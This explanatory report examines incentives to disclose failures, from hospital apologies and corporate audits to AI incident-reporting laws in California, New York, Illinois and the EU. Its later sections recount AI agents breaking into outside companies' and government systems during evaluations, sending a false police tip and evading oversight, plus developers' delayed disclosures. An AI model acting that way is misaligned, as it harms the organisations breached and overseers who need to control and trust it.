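Doctors and hospitals traditionally said little after a mistake because they feared lawsuits. Starting in 2001, the University of Michigan's health system instead investigated injuries, told patients what it found, and offered compensation when its care had been at fault. When it believed the care had been reasonable, it explained why and was prepared to defend itself in court.

Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported the results in 2010. New compensation claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The hospital's liability costs fell too. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the same period.

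In 2007 David Studdert and colleagues had predicted the reverse: disclosure would probably increase claims, because most patients never learn that a mistake injured them. Studdert had earlier found that 97% of patients injured through negligence in Utah and Colorado did not sue. Suppose that, in every 100 such patients, disclosure dissuades two of the three who would have sued but prompts five of the other 97 to sue. Claims would then double from three to six.

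A 2018 study, also led by Kachalia, compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted programmes like Michigan's with similar hospitals that had not. New claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not get worse at any of them, so honesty seems to have been affordable but did not reliably save money. The Michigan and Massachusetts programmes both offered compensation as well as disclosure, so their results do not show what would happen if a hospital admitted a mistake and left the patient to sue.

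Laws that only protect apologies have done worse. Most American states bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. In 2019, Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied the effects of these laws using eight years of claims from a large insurer. The laws made little difference for surgeons, but other doctors became more likely to be sued and paid more on average to resolve a claim. The researchers suggest, much as Studdert did, that an apology can alert a patient to a mistake she would otherwise have missed. She can then look for other evidence, even though she can't use the apology in court. The laws may have affected surgeons less because their patients are more likely to notice a mistake without an apology.

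### Why a firm may stop looking

A firm can avoid a penalty for hiding a known failure either by reporting the failures it finds or by not looking for any. The law on wilful blindness does not cover a firm that never planned a test and had no particular reason to suspect a fault.

Internal audits deter some crimes by employees, but they also create evidence of the crimes they don't deter, and the company is liable for those even though it tried to prevent them. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described this problem in 1994 and returned to it in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012).

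Suppose a firm's employees pay 10 bribes a year and the government discovers one in ten. With regular audits, the employees pay only six, but the audit files and extra witnesses raise the government's chance of discovering each to 40%. The firm now faces an average of 2.4 fines a year instead of one, even though auditing prevented four bribes. Larger fines increase the extra amount the firm expects to pay if it audits.

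| Fine for each bribe the government discovers | Average fines a year without audits | Average fines a year with audits |
|---|---|---|
| $10m for every firm | $10m | $24m |
| $50m for every firm | $50m | $120m |
| $30m for firms without audits, $10m for firms with them | $30m | $24m |

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows a similar problem in product testing: firms may test less if they must publish the results. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or risky. Buyers will pay $100 million for it if they know it is safe and $40 million if they know it is risky. If firms must disclose every result, a tested product earns $70 million on average, the same amount buyers would pay for an untested one. The firm gains nothing from a test, so it will not pay for one.

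If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers will be suspicious of silence, but they cannot tell a firm with a bad result from one that never tested. If half of all firms test, a product with no published result is worth $60 million on average. A firm that tests has an even chance of $100 million or $60 million, so it can expect $80 million and would pay up to $20 million for the test. Buyers don't see the bad results, but they do see some good results from tests that would not otherwise have been run.

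Compulsory disclosure is still better once the firm has the information, because buyers can then avoid the risky product. Whether it is better overall depends on how much testing it discourages. Polinsky and Shavell also find that the difference between the rules disappears if the firm must pay for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless. The firm then bears the cost of the risk whatever buyers know, so it has no reason to hide a bad result. The problem is therefore worst where victims cannot easily sue or must prove negligence.

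Testing can also provide evidence for a later jury. In an experiment published in 2000, Viscusi gave nearly 500 adults accounts of a carmaker that had decided not to fix a hazard. They tended to award more in damages if the company had first compared the cost of the repair with the lives it would save. Awards also tended to be higher when the company had used a higher value for a life, which would normally lead it to make safer cars, perhaps because this gave people a larger number to start from.

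Real juries have reacted in a similar way. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to six people burned when a fuel tank caught fire. Their lawyers relied on a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer put the cost of deaths in such fires at $2.40 a car. A judge cut the award to about $1.2 billion. A careful lawyer could conclude from such cases that engineers should not write these memos, but a company that doesn't estimate a danger is less likely to find it worth fixing.

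### Penalising the failure to look

In 1997 Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed, as a remedy, penalising the company separately for failing to monitor its employees, failing to report what it finds and failing to cooperate. A company that monitors, reports and cooperates would still pay something for the crime, so it would still have a reason to prevent crime.

The last row of the bribery table shows how the penalty for not monitoring works. For each bribe the government discovers, a firm pays $30 million if it doesn't audit and $10 million if it does. Auditing therefore saves the firm $6 million a year, before the cost of the audits. Once an audit finds a bribe, staying silent costs the firm $4 million on average, because it faces a 40% chance of a $10 million fine. It will report the bribe if the fine for a reported bribe is slightly below $4 million. All six bribes then come to light,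 and the firm pays just under $24 million in total. Without the $30 million penalty, it would do better to stop auditing and pay a total of $10 million.

The sentencing guidelines follow this plan in outline, but Arlen argues that they reduce fines too little, especially for large firms whose managers took part in the crime. She cites a study she wrote with Cindy Alexander and Mark Cohen, which found that crimes at public companies were no shorter after the guidelines took effect in 1991 than before. If the guidelines had led firms to find and report crimes sooner, the crimes should have become shorter. This evidence is indirect, since the courts see only the crimes that someone discovered. Prosecutors have since offered firms much more leniency by declining to charge them.

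A harder problem is telling real monitoring from monitoring done for show. A company can hire compliance officers and write a code of conduct while making sure that nobody investigates the areas where it has problems. The regulator must judge whether the monitoring was good enough, often after a failure that makes any gap look obvious. Honest firms may stop paying for audits if the regulator is too strict to give them credit for them, but firms will buy the cheapest programme that passes if the regulator is too lenient.

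The EPA avoids part of this problem by rewarding results. A firm gets the full discount only if its audits found the violation it reports. But the discount is available only to firms that report something, so it has no effect on a firm that neither looks for violations nor reports them. Such firms would have to face a penalty for not looking, or inspectors who check for violations themselves.

### When honesty has paid

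None of these studies varied only the severity of the penalty for concealment, so they cannot show how much severity alone affects honest reporting. They offer better evidence on when people come forward and whether they benefit from it.

People report more readily when they can rely on the promised protection. A pilot knows the terms in advance and has a stamped receipt for the report. The FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. In the years that Files and colleagues studied, companies dealing with the SEC knew much less about how cooperation would affect their penalties. Settlements mentioned that a company had received credit for its help, but not what the penalty would have been without it, and some lawyers doubted that full cooperation was worthwhile.

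Reporting a violation also has to lead to fixing its cause. Even after the Southwest case, the FAA often did not know why airlines had committed the violations they reported, partly because it did not require them to find out. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure* criticised the FAA for this in 2014. An airline could therefore correct a violation without fixing its cause, and the violation could happen again.

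Finally, firms are more likely to disclose a problem when they expect someone else to find it anyway. In Stafford's data, a typical facility with a poor record was about ten times as likely to be inspected as one with a clean record, and many times more likely to disclose a violation (0.22% against 0.01%). Some of that difference must arise because facilities with poor records have more violations to disclose. But across all facilities, those that inspectors had not visited for five years were also less likely to disclose, even after Stafford controlled for past violations.

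Inspections also seem to make firms more likely to keep the promises they make when they confess. In research published in 2010, Short and Toffel found that firms were more likely to carry out their promises to police themselves when inspectors visited often, and less likely when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of punishment. Short said in *Virtue or Else*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that watching firms is more effective than warning them. In Becker's theory, a regulator can replace inspectors with larger fines, which cost less. If Short and Toffel are right, larger fines are a poor substitute when the regulator wants firms to keep looking for their own failures.

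## What must AI developers report, and what does silence or falsehood cost?

The reporting rules for AI developers are new, whereas airlines and polluters report to regulators with decades of practice. No American federal law specifically targets dangerous behaviour by AI models. The duty to report it comes from the European Union and three American states. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027.

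### California

California's Senate Bill 53 follows the approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is named after. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks what they say. The bill's full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large, and must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute by helping someone make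 or release a weapon of mass destruction, by evading human control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful oversight.

The reporting threshold, the level of harm or danger at which a developer must report, is a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
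- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the deception category covers near misses, because the other three require actual harm. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

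A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request, but from 2027 the Office will produce an annual summary that does not name developers.

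The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The limit is the same whether the developer fails to report an incident, makes a false statement that the law prohibits, or fails to follow its own framework. A large developer that did each of these once would owe at most $3 million. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

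The ban on false statements is wider than most such laws because it exempts a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can therefore break the law by carelessly saying something false that it believes. But the ban is also narrower than most, because it covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk and, for large developers, whether they follow their frameworks. A developer that falsely denied a minor break-in by one of its models could argue that its denial was about none of these.

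Developers may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously and send them monthly updates on the company's response.

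Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's protections. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer on a product team who reports a violation, but she may have no protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law. Many AI incidents may be of that kind.

Whistleblowers matter in California because SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

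A watchdog group, the Midas Project, has twice accused OpenAI of failing to meet commitments that SB 53 makes binding. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its framework required, which OpenAI disputes (Fortune, 2026). In September it alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check both accusations against published documents, but they can't discover an unreported incident that way.

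### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Both laws use California's definitions of a frontier developer and a critical safety incident almost word for word.

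The state laws differ mainly in their deadlines. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same deadline. California allows 15 days, which begin only when an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

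Suppose a developer finds strong signs of a critical safety incident on 1 March and confirms it on 21 March. It must report to New York and Illinois by 4 March but, on Route Fifty's reading, has until 5 April to report to California. California's rule also gives a developer some reason to investigate slowly, since each day it takes to confirm the incident makes the deadline a day later.

In both states, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer already penalized for one lie therefore risks a larger penalty for telling another, which is a small example of marginal deterrence.

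New York developers report to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing reports to the state's Attorney General. Illinois developers report to the state's emergency management agency and directly to its Attorney General. In both states the Attorney General brings the lawsuits over unreported incidents and broken frameworks. American pilots, by contrast, report to NASA because it cannot punish them. None of the three state laws promises a developer a lower penalty for reporting promptly, and the state could use a report to help prove that the developer broke its own framework.

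Illinois has whistleblower rules similar to California's, while New York's act has none. To help detect violations, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether they follow the rules on frameworks and public statements, and developers must publish the auditor's report with any permitted redactions. The duty to have a framework also starts then, so during 2027 Illinois will probably be able to fine developers only for silence, false statements and missing paperwork.

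New York can extend its reporting rules without a new law. The office that receives the reports may require further information if it decides that this would improve safety and transparency.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI systems with particular uses, such as screening job applicants. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

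The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can fine a developer solely for refusing a request for information.

For AI systems, Article 99 of the AI Act sets a much lower maximum fine for misleading a regulator than for the main violations, as EU competition law does. For general-purpose models, Article 101 sets the same maximum for both. The table applies both articles to a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

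| Violation | Maximum fine | Company with €10bn turnover |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems: a banned use | 7% or €35m | €700m |
| AI systems: breaking most other duties | 3% or €15m | €300m |
| AI systems: misleading an authority that asks for information | 1% or €7.5m | €100m |
| General-purpose models: breaking a duty, such as reporting incidents | 3% or €15m | €300m |
| General-purpose models: misleading the Commission when it asks for information | 3% or €15m | €300m |

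A company that uses AI in a banned way therefore faces a maximum fine seven times as high for the use as for lying about it. For a developer of a general-purpose model, the maximum is the same for lying about a failure as for the failure itself, although equal maximums can still lead to different fines, as in Meta's case in Ireland.

### Does a break-in without physical harm count?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody was physically hurt, and lawyers and officials disagree about whether the law required OpenAI to report the break-in.

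California officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report of the incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

The wording of the law mostly supports Snow. The break-in killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Whether it fits the category for models that deceive their developers is more arguable. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but a test of hacking skill might not qualify. The law also lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely getting past its controls, and that this deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of mass death or enormous damage.

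New York and Illinois would face the same difficulty, because they use the same definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no known case of an AI agent escaping its limits has clearly met that definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says California's governor should have signed his original, broader bill instead of vetoing it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

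EU law is less clear. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face break-in arguably caused none of these, in which case OpenAI had no duty to report it.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues instead that OpenAI did have to report the incident, but warns that future incidents may fall outside the law. The Commission's guidance supports a broad reading by counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding. The Act's own definition of a serious incident may also cover some break-ins. For example, if an agent copied customers' personal data, the developer might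 have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. A break-in that exposed no personal data and damaged nothing would be much harder to fit into the definition.

OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. The Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. If the narrow reading is right, OpenAI broke no reporting duty by saying too little. Even on the broad reading, it could object to a fine for anything it did in July, because the Commission could not impose fines until August. But if the Commission now formally asks OpenAI for information, it can fine the company for a misleading answer, whether or not OpenAI had to report the break-in.

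### American federal law

Federal law governs AI developers mainly through rules that also apply to other companies. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the main ones.

A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. This rule covers the company's own systems and data, so if a developer's agent breaks into another firm, the victim is usually the one that has to consider whether to tell investors. State data breach laws also focus on the firm that lost the data, and they apply only if certain kinds of personal information were exposed.

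The rule against misleading investors also protects people who buy shares in private companies. Silence alone doesn't violate it, but a developer that tells investors its models are under control while hiding evidence that they are not could face a lawsuit like the one against Alphabet.

The FTC can act against a developer that deceives consumers about safety, for instance by hiding known weaknesses or making false claims about its safeguards. In a first case of deception, the FTC can usually order the company to change its conduct but not fine it, as with Uber.

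A developer may have no duty to report an incident to a federal agency, but section 1001 requires any report it does make to be truthful. Section 1001 does not normally cover a lie told only to a state office, such as the one that receives California's reports.

The break-in itself is hard to prosecute. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without permission. A developer whose agent acts on its own may not have intended that. Merken and Scarcella write that prosecutors could still argue that the developer knowingly or recklessly allowed the misconduct.

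Congress is considering several bills that would add a duty to report. One, the FRONTIER Act, would require reports within 72 hours and create a public register of the largest developers. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident it lists require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 article on the forum LessWrong. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would make developers report attempts by their models to evade human oversight, and a Senate proposal that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law yet clearly required developers to report such incidents.

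### What each law punishes

| Law | Deadline and recipient | Maximum for not reporting | Maximum for a false statement | Maximum for the failure itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, Office of Emergency Services | $1m | $1m | $1m, if the developer broke its own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours, Department of Financial Services | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m, if the developer broke its own framework |
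| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | 72 hours, emergency agency and Attorney General | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m, if the developer broke its own framework (duty starts in 2028) |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Without undue delay, AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15m | 3% of turnover or €15m, if the Commission had asked for the information | 3% of turnover or €15m, if the developer broke a safety duty |
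| US section 1001 | No duty to report | None | Five years in prison; usually $500,000 for a company | None |

The three states set the same 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that put lives in immediate danger. They penalize only large developers for failing to report, making false statements about their frameworks or violating those frameworks.

When a developer follows its framework and a critical safety incident happens anyway, the state laws punish only concealment of the incident. If the developer reports on time, it owes no penalty under these laws, though injured people can still sue it under other laws.

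The states can punish both the failure and the concealment if the developer also broke its framework, for example by skipping a test it had promised to run. The developer writes that framework itself, so a company that promises less has fewer ways to break it. The law limits this by listing ten topics that every framework must address and by making developers publish the result, but developers still decide most of the substance. The EU has a stronger legal basis for punishing both, because the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks.

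When an incident falls below the reporting threshold and the developer has followed its framework, the states don't punish the developer for the failure or for not reporting it. California's officials judged that the Hugging Face break-in fell below that threshold, so OpenAI could have told the state nothing about it without breaking SB 53's reporting rule. The same would have been true if the break-in had hit a hundred companies and been equally harmless.

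## What have AI developers disclosed or held back, and what followed?

The closest precedent for an AI developer hiding a failure is the case of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi subsidiary. In 2024 Cruise admitted to committing a federal crime by leaving the worst part of an accident out of a report.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

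According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA, the car safety regulator, in a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although the report had to cover what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

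Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what went wrong. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, rather than a plan to deceive them. *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation* (Liedtke, 2024) reports the firm's finding that Cruise's staff at first believed California's regulators had seen video of the dragging. When managers learned that the regulators had not, they were too preoccupied with the company's reputation to correct the misunderstanding. Ten months later, Cruise accepted a harsher account in a deferred prosecution agreement, admitting that it gave NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Both accounts could be true if they describe different people at Cruise, or the same people at different times.

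Cruise paid three fines for what it had said or left out. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, and the criminal fine was $500,000, the same amount BP paid for obstructing Congress. California's Public Utilities Commission could have fined it up to $1.5 million. Cruise offered $75,000, and they settled on $112,500, according to TTNews' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, less than one day's share of the $1 billion in revenue that General Motors had expected from Cruise in 2025. They were also smaller than the $8 million to $12 million that, according to press reports, Cruise paid the injured woman.

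Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended its permits to run cars without drivers, and the company soon stopped its driverless service everywhere. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

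The concealment explains only part of what happened to Cruise. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits, it said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that the cars were not safe for the public. It might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been honest, though perhaps for less time. General Motors said it was leaving the business because of growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had been losing billions of dollars before the accident, and by 2024 it was testing cars again in Arizona with safety drivers. Because of the cover-up, Cruise lost its managers and much of its regulators' trust when it needed both, but its financial losses might have forced it to close anyway.

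### Tesla's late crash reports

The rule that required Cruise's report also applies to carmakers whose driver-assistance systems are involved in serious crashes. They must report some of these crashes to NHTSA within a day of learning about them and others within five days. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months after the crashes.

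Tesla blamed its late crash reports on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. If that is right, the reports were late but nobody concealed anything. NHTSA set out to find the cause and extent of the delays, whether the reports left out any required data, and whether Tesla still had crashes to report.

The case matters to AI developers because their reports also depend on automatic records. A company that runs millions of tests may have a record of a failure for months before anyone reads it.

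### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI publicly disclosed its most serious known incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the same month it happened, and notified the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta note that it also published a technical report and let an outside organisation investigate. That organisation, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its findings in August.

California took no action, because its officials decided that the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. The European Commission reacted more strongly.

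### OpenAI and RubyGems

OpenAI did not formally report another incident to the EU. In an account published on 11 September, independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026 and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

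A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly, so that it covers the Hugging Face incident but not these two.

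If that reading is correct, OpenAI owed the AI Office no report about RubyGems, and its silence was not concealment. But the AI Office could not judge how serious the incident was until outsiders published their account. Companies that decide for themselves which incidents are serious will tend to leave out those a regulator might have judged differently.

### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

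The best-documented delay concerns an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public parts of the site. Documents the government later gave to parliament show who knew what and when, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence in Australian time.

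| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its site | 88 |
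| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI could not have concealed the breach before it knew about it, so only part of the 83 days before the email can count as concealment, although they are often treated as one long delay. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, then waited at least 29 days, roughly twice as long as California allows for reporting a critical safety incident. It later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

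OpenAI made the delay worse by reporting the breach to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where its email sat unread for almost 36 hours. A company that wanted the government's attention would have phoned someone. The email itself was candid. OpenAI described what the agent had done, said there was no evidence that the agent had seen personal information, and offered a briefing.

The Australian government was also slow. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email, and the public heard about the breach only in late September. The documents show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

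Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese said he had expressed "extreme concern" about the incident and disappointment that the company took "way too long" to report it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). He also called how OpenAI reported it unacceptable and said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges.

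On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' access to Australian agencies' systems and for its own response. It named four agencies whose systems the models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI and cyber risk (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

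The government's review made 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all in November. Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose large fines, and to require developers to report hacks and other serious incidents quickly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The review also called for tougher criminal laws. These rules will be part of an AI law that the government wants to introduce in 2027, so OpenAI's delay may do more harm to the whole industry than to OpenAI itself.

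### Google and Anthropic

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked it for comment. Similarly, in 2018 Google announced a Google+ bug as the same newspaper was publishing the story. The comparison is limited because a company can tell the victims of a break-in long before it tells the public, and may have no duty to tell the public at all. Google also had less control over this secret than over the Google+ bug, because the outside laboratory knew about it.

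Anthropic's Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself, and they were public by the end of July. It also published a detailed report on them.

In October, Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, a Claude model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". As with the Medicare portal, some of that time passed before anyone at the company knew.

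### Requests for information, not yet an investigation

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August (ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which became public in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

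Several reports, including Fischer and Presta's, describe this step as an investigation, but the Commission does not. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to answer questions, but the Commission has not formally accused either of breaking the law.

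If it does, the companies could argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers both sets of break-ins, because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might still treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act allows this.

The requests mostly concern the failures rather than how quickly the companies reported them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission also asked whether the agents had breached any organisations based in the EU.

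### OpenAI's promises

On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, its term for models behaving in ways it did not intend. The system covers cases in which models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. This makes it much broader than the state laws, which leave out most near misses. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a process for employees to report safety problems internally.

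The timing suggests that outside pressure contributed to OpenAI's announcement, which came five days after the researchers published their account of RubyGems and six days after OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Because the system is voluntary, OpenAI also decides whether it has kept its promise. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would first have to learn about the undisclosed incident.

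OpenAI has already been accused of breaking a legally enforceable promise. In May it published the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, in which it committed to rating each new model's risk from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. According to Forlini, the Midas Project says that OpenAI published no such ratings for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, and counts at least three violations in 2026, which would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

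OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It did publish assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older set of rules, its Preparedness Framework. Those assessments put Astra in the highest risk category for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that the older rules do not assess loss of control, the risk that the break-ins made prominent.

The dispute is about missing assessments, and nobody has shown that OpenAI was hiding bad results. OpenAI may have done the assessments without publishing them, done them under another name, or not done them at all. Only the first would come close to concealment. In the last case, OpenAI would have failed to check for bad results.

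### Was the reaction to the delay or to the failure?

The five incidents whose dates are known came to light in different ways.

| Incident | Who made it public | Time before the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | OpenAI | Less than a month |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | Independent researchers | Three to four months |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Australia's prime minister | About three months |
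| Google: three companies | Google, after a newspaper asked | Nearly two months |
| Anthropic: false police tip | Anthropic | More than two months |

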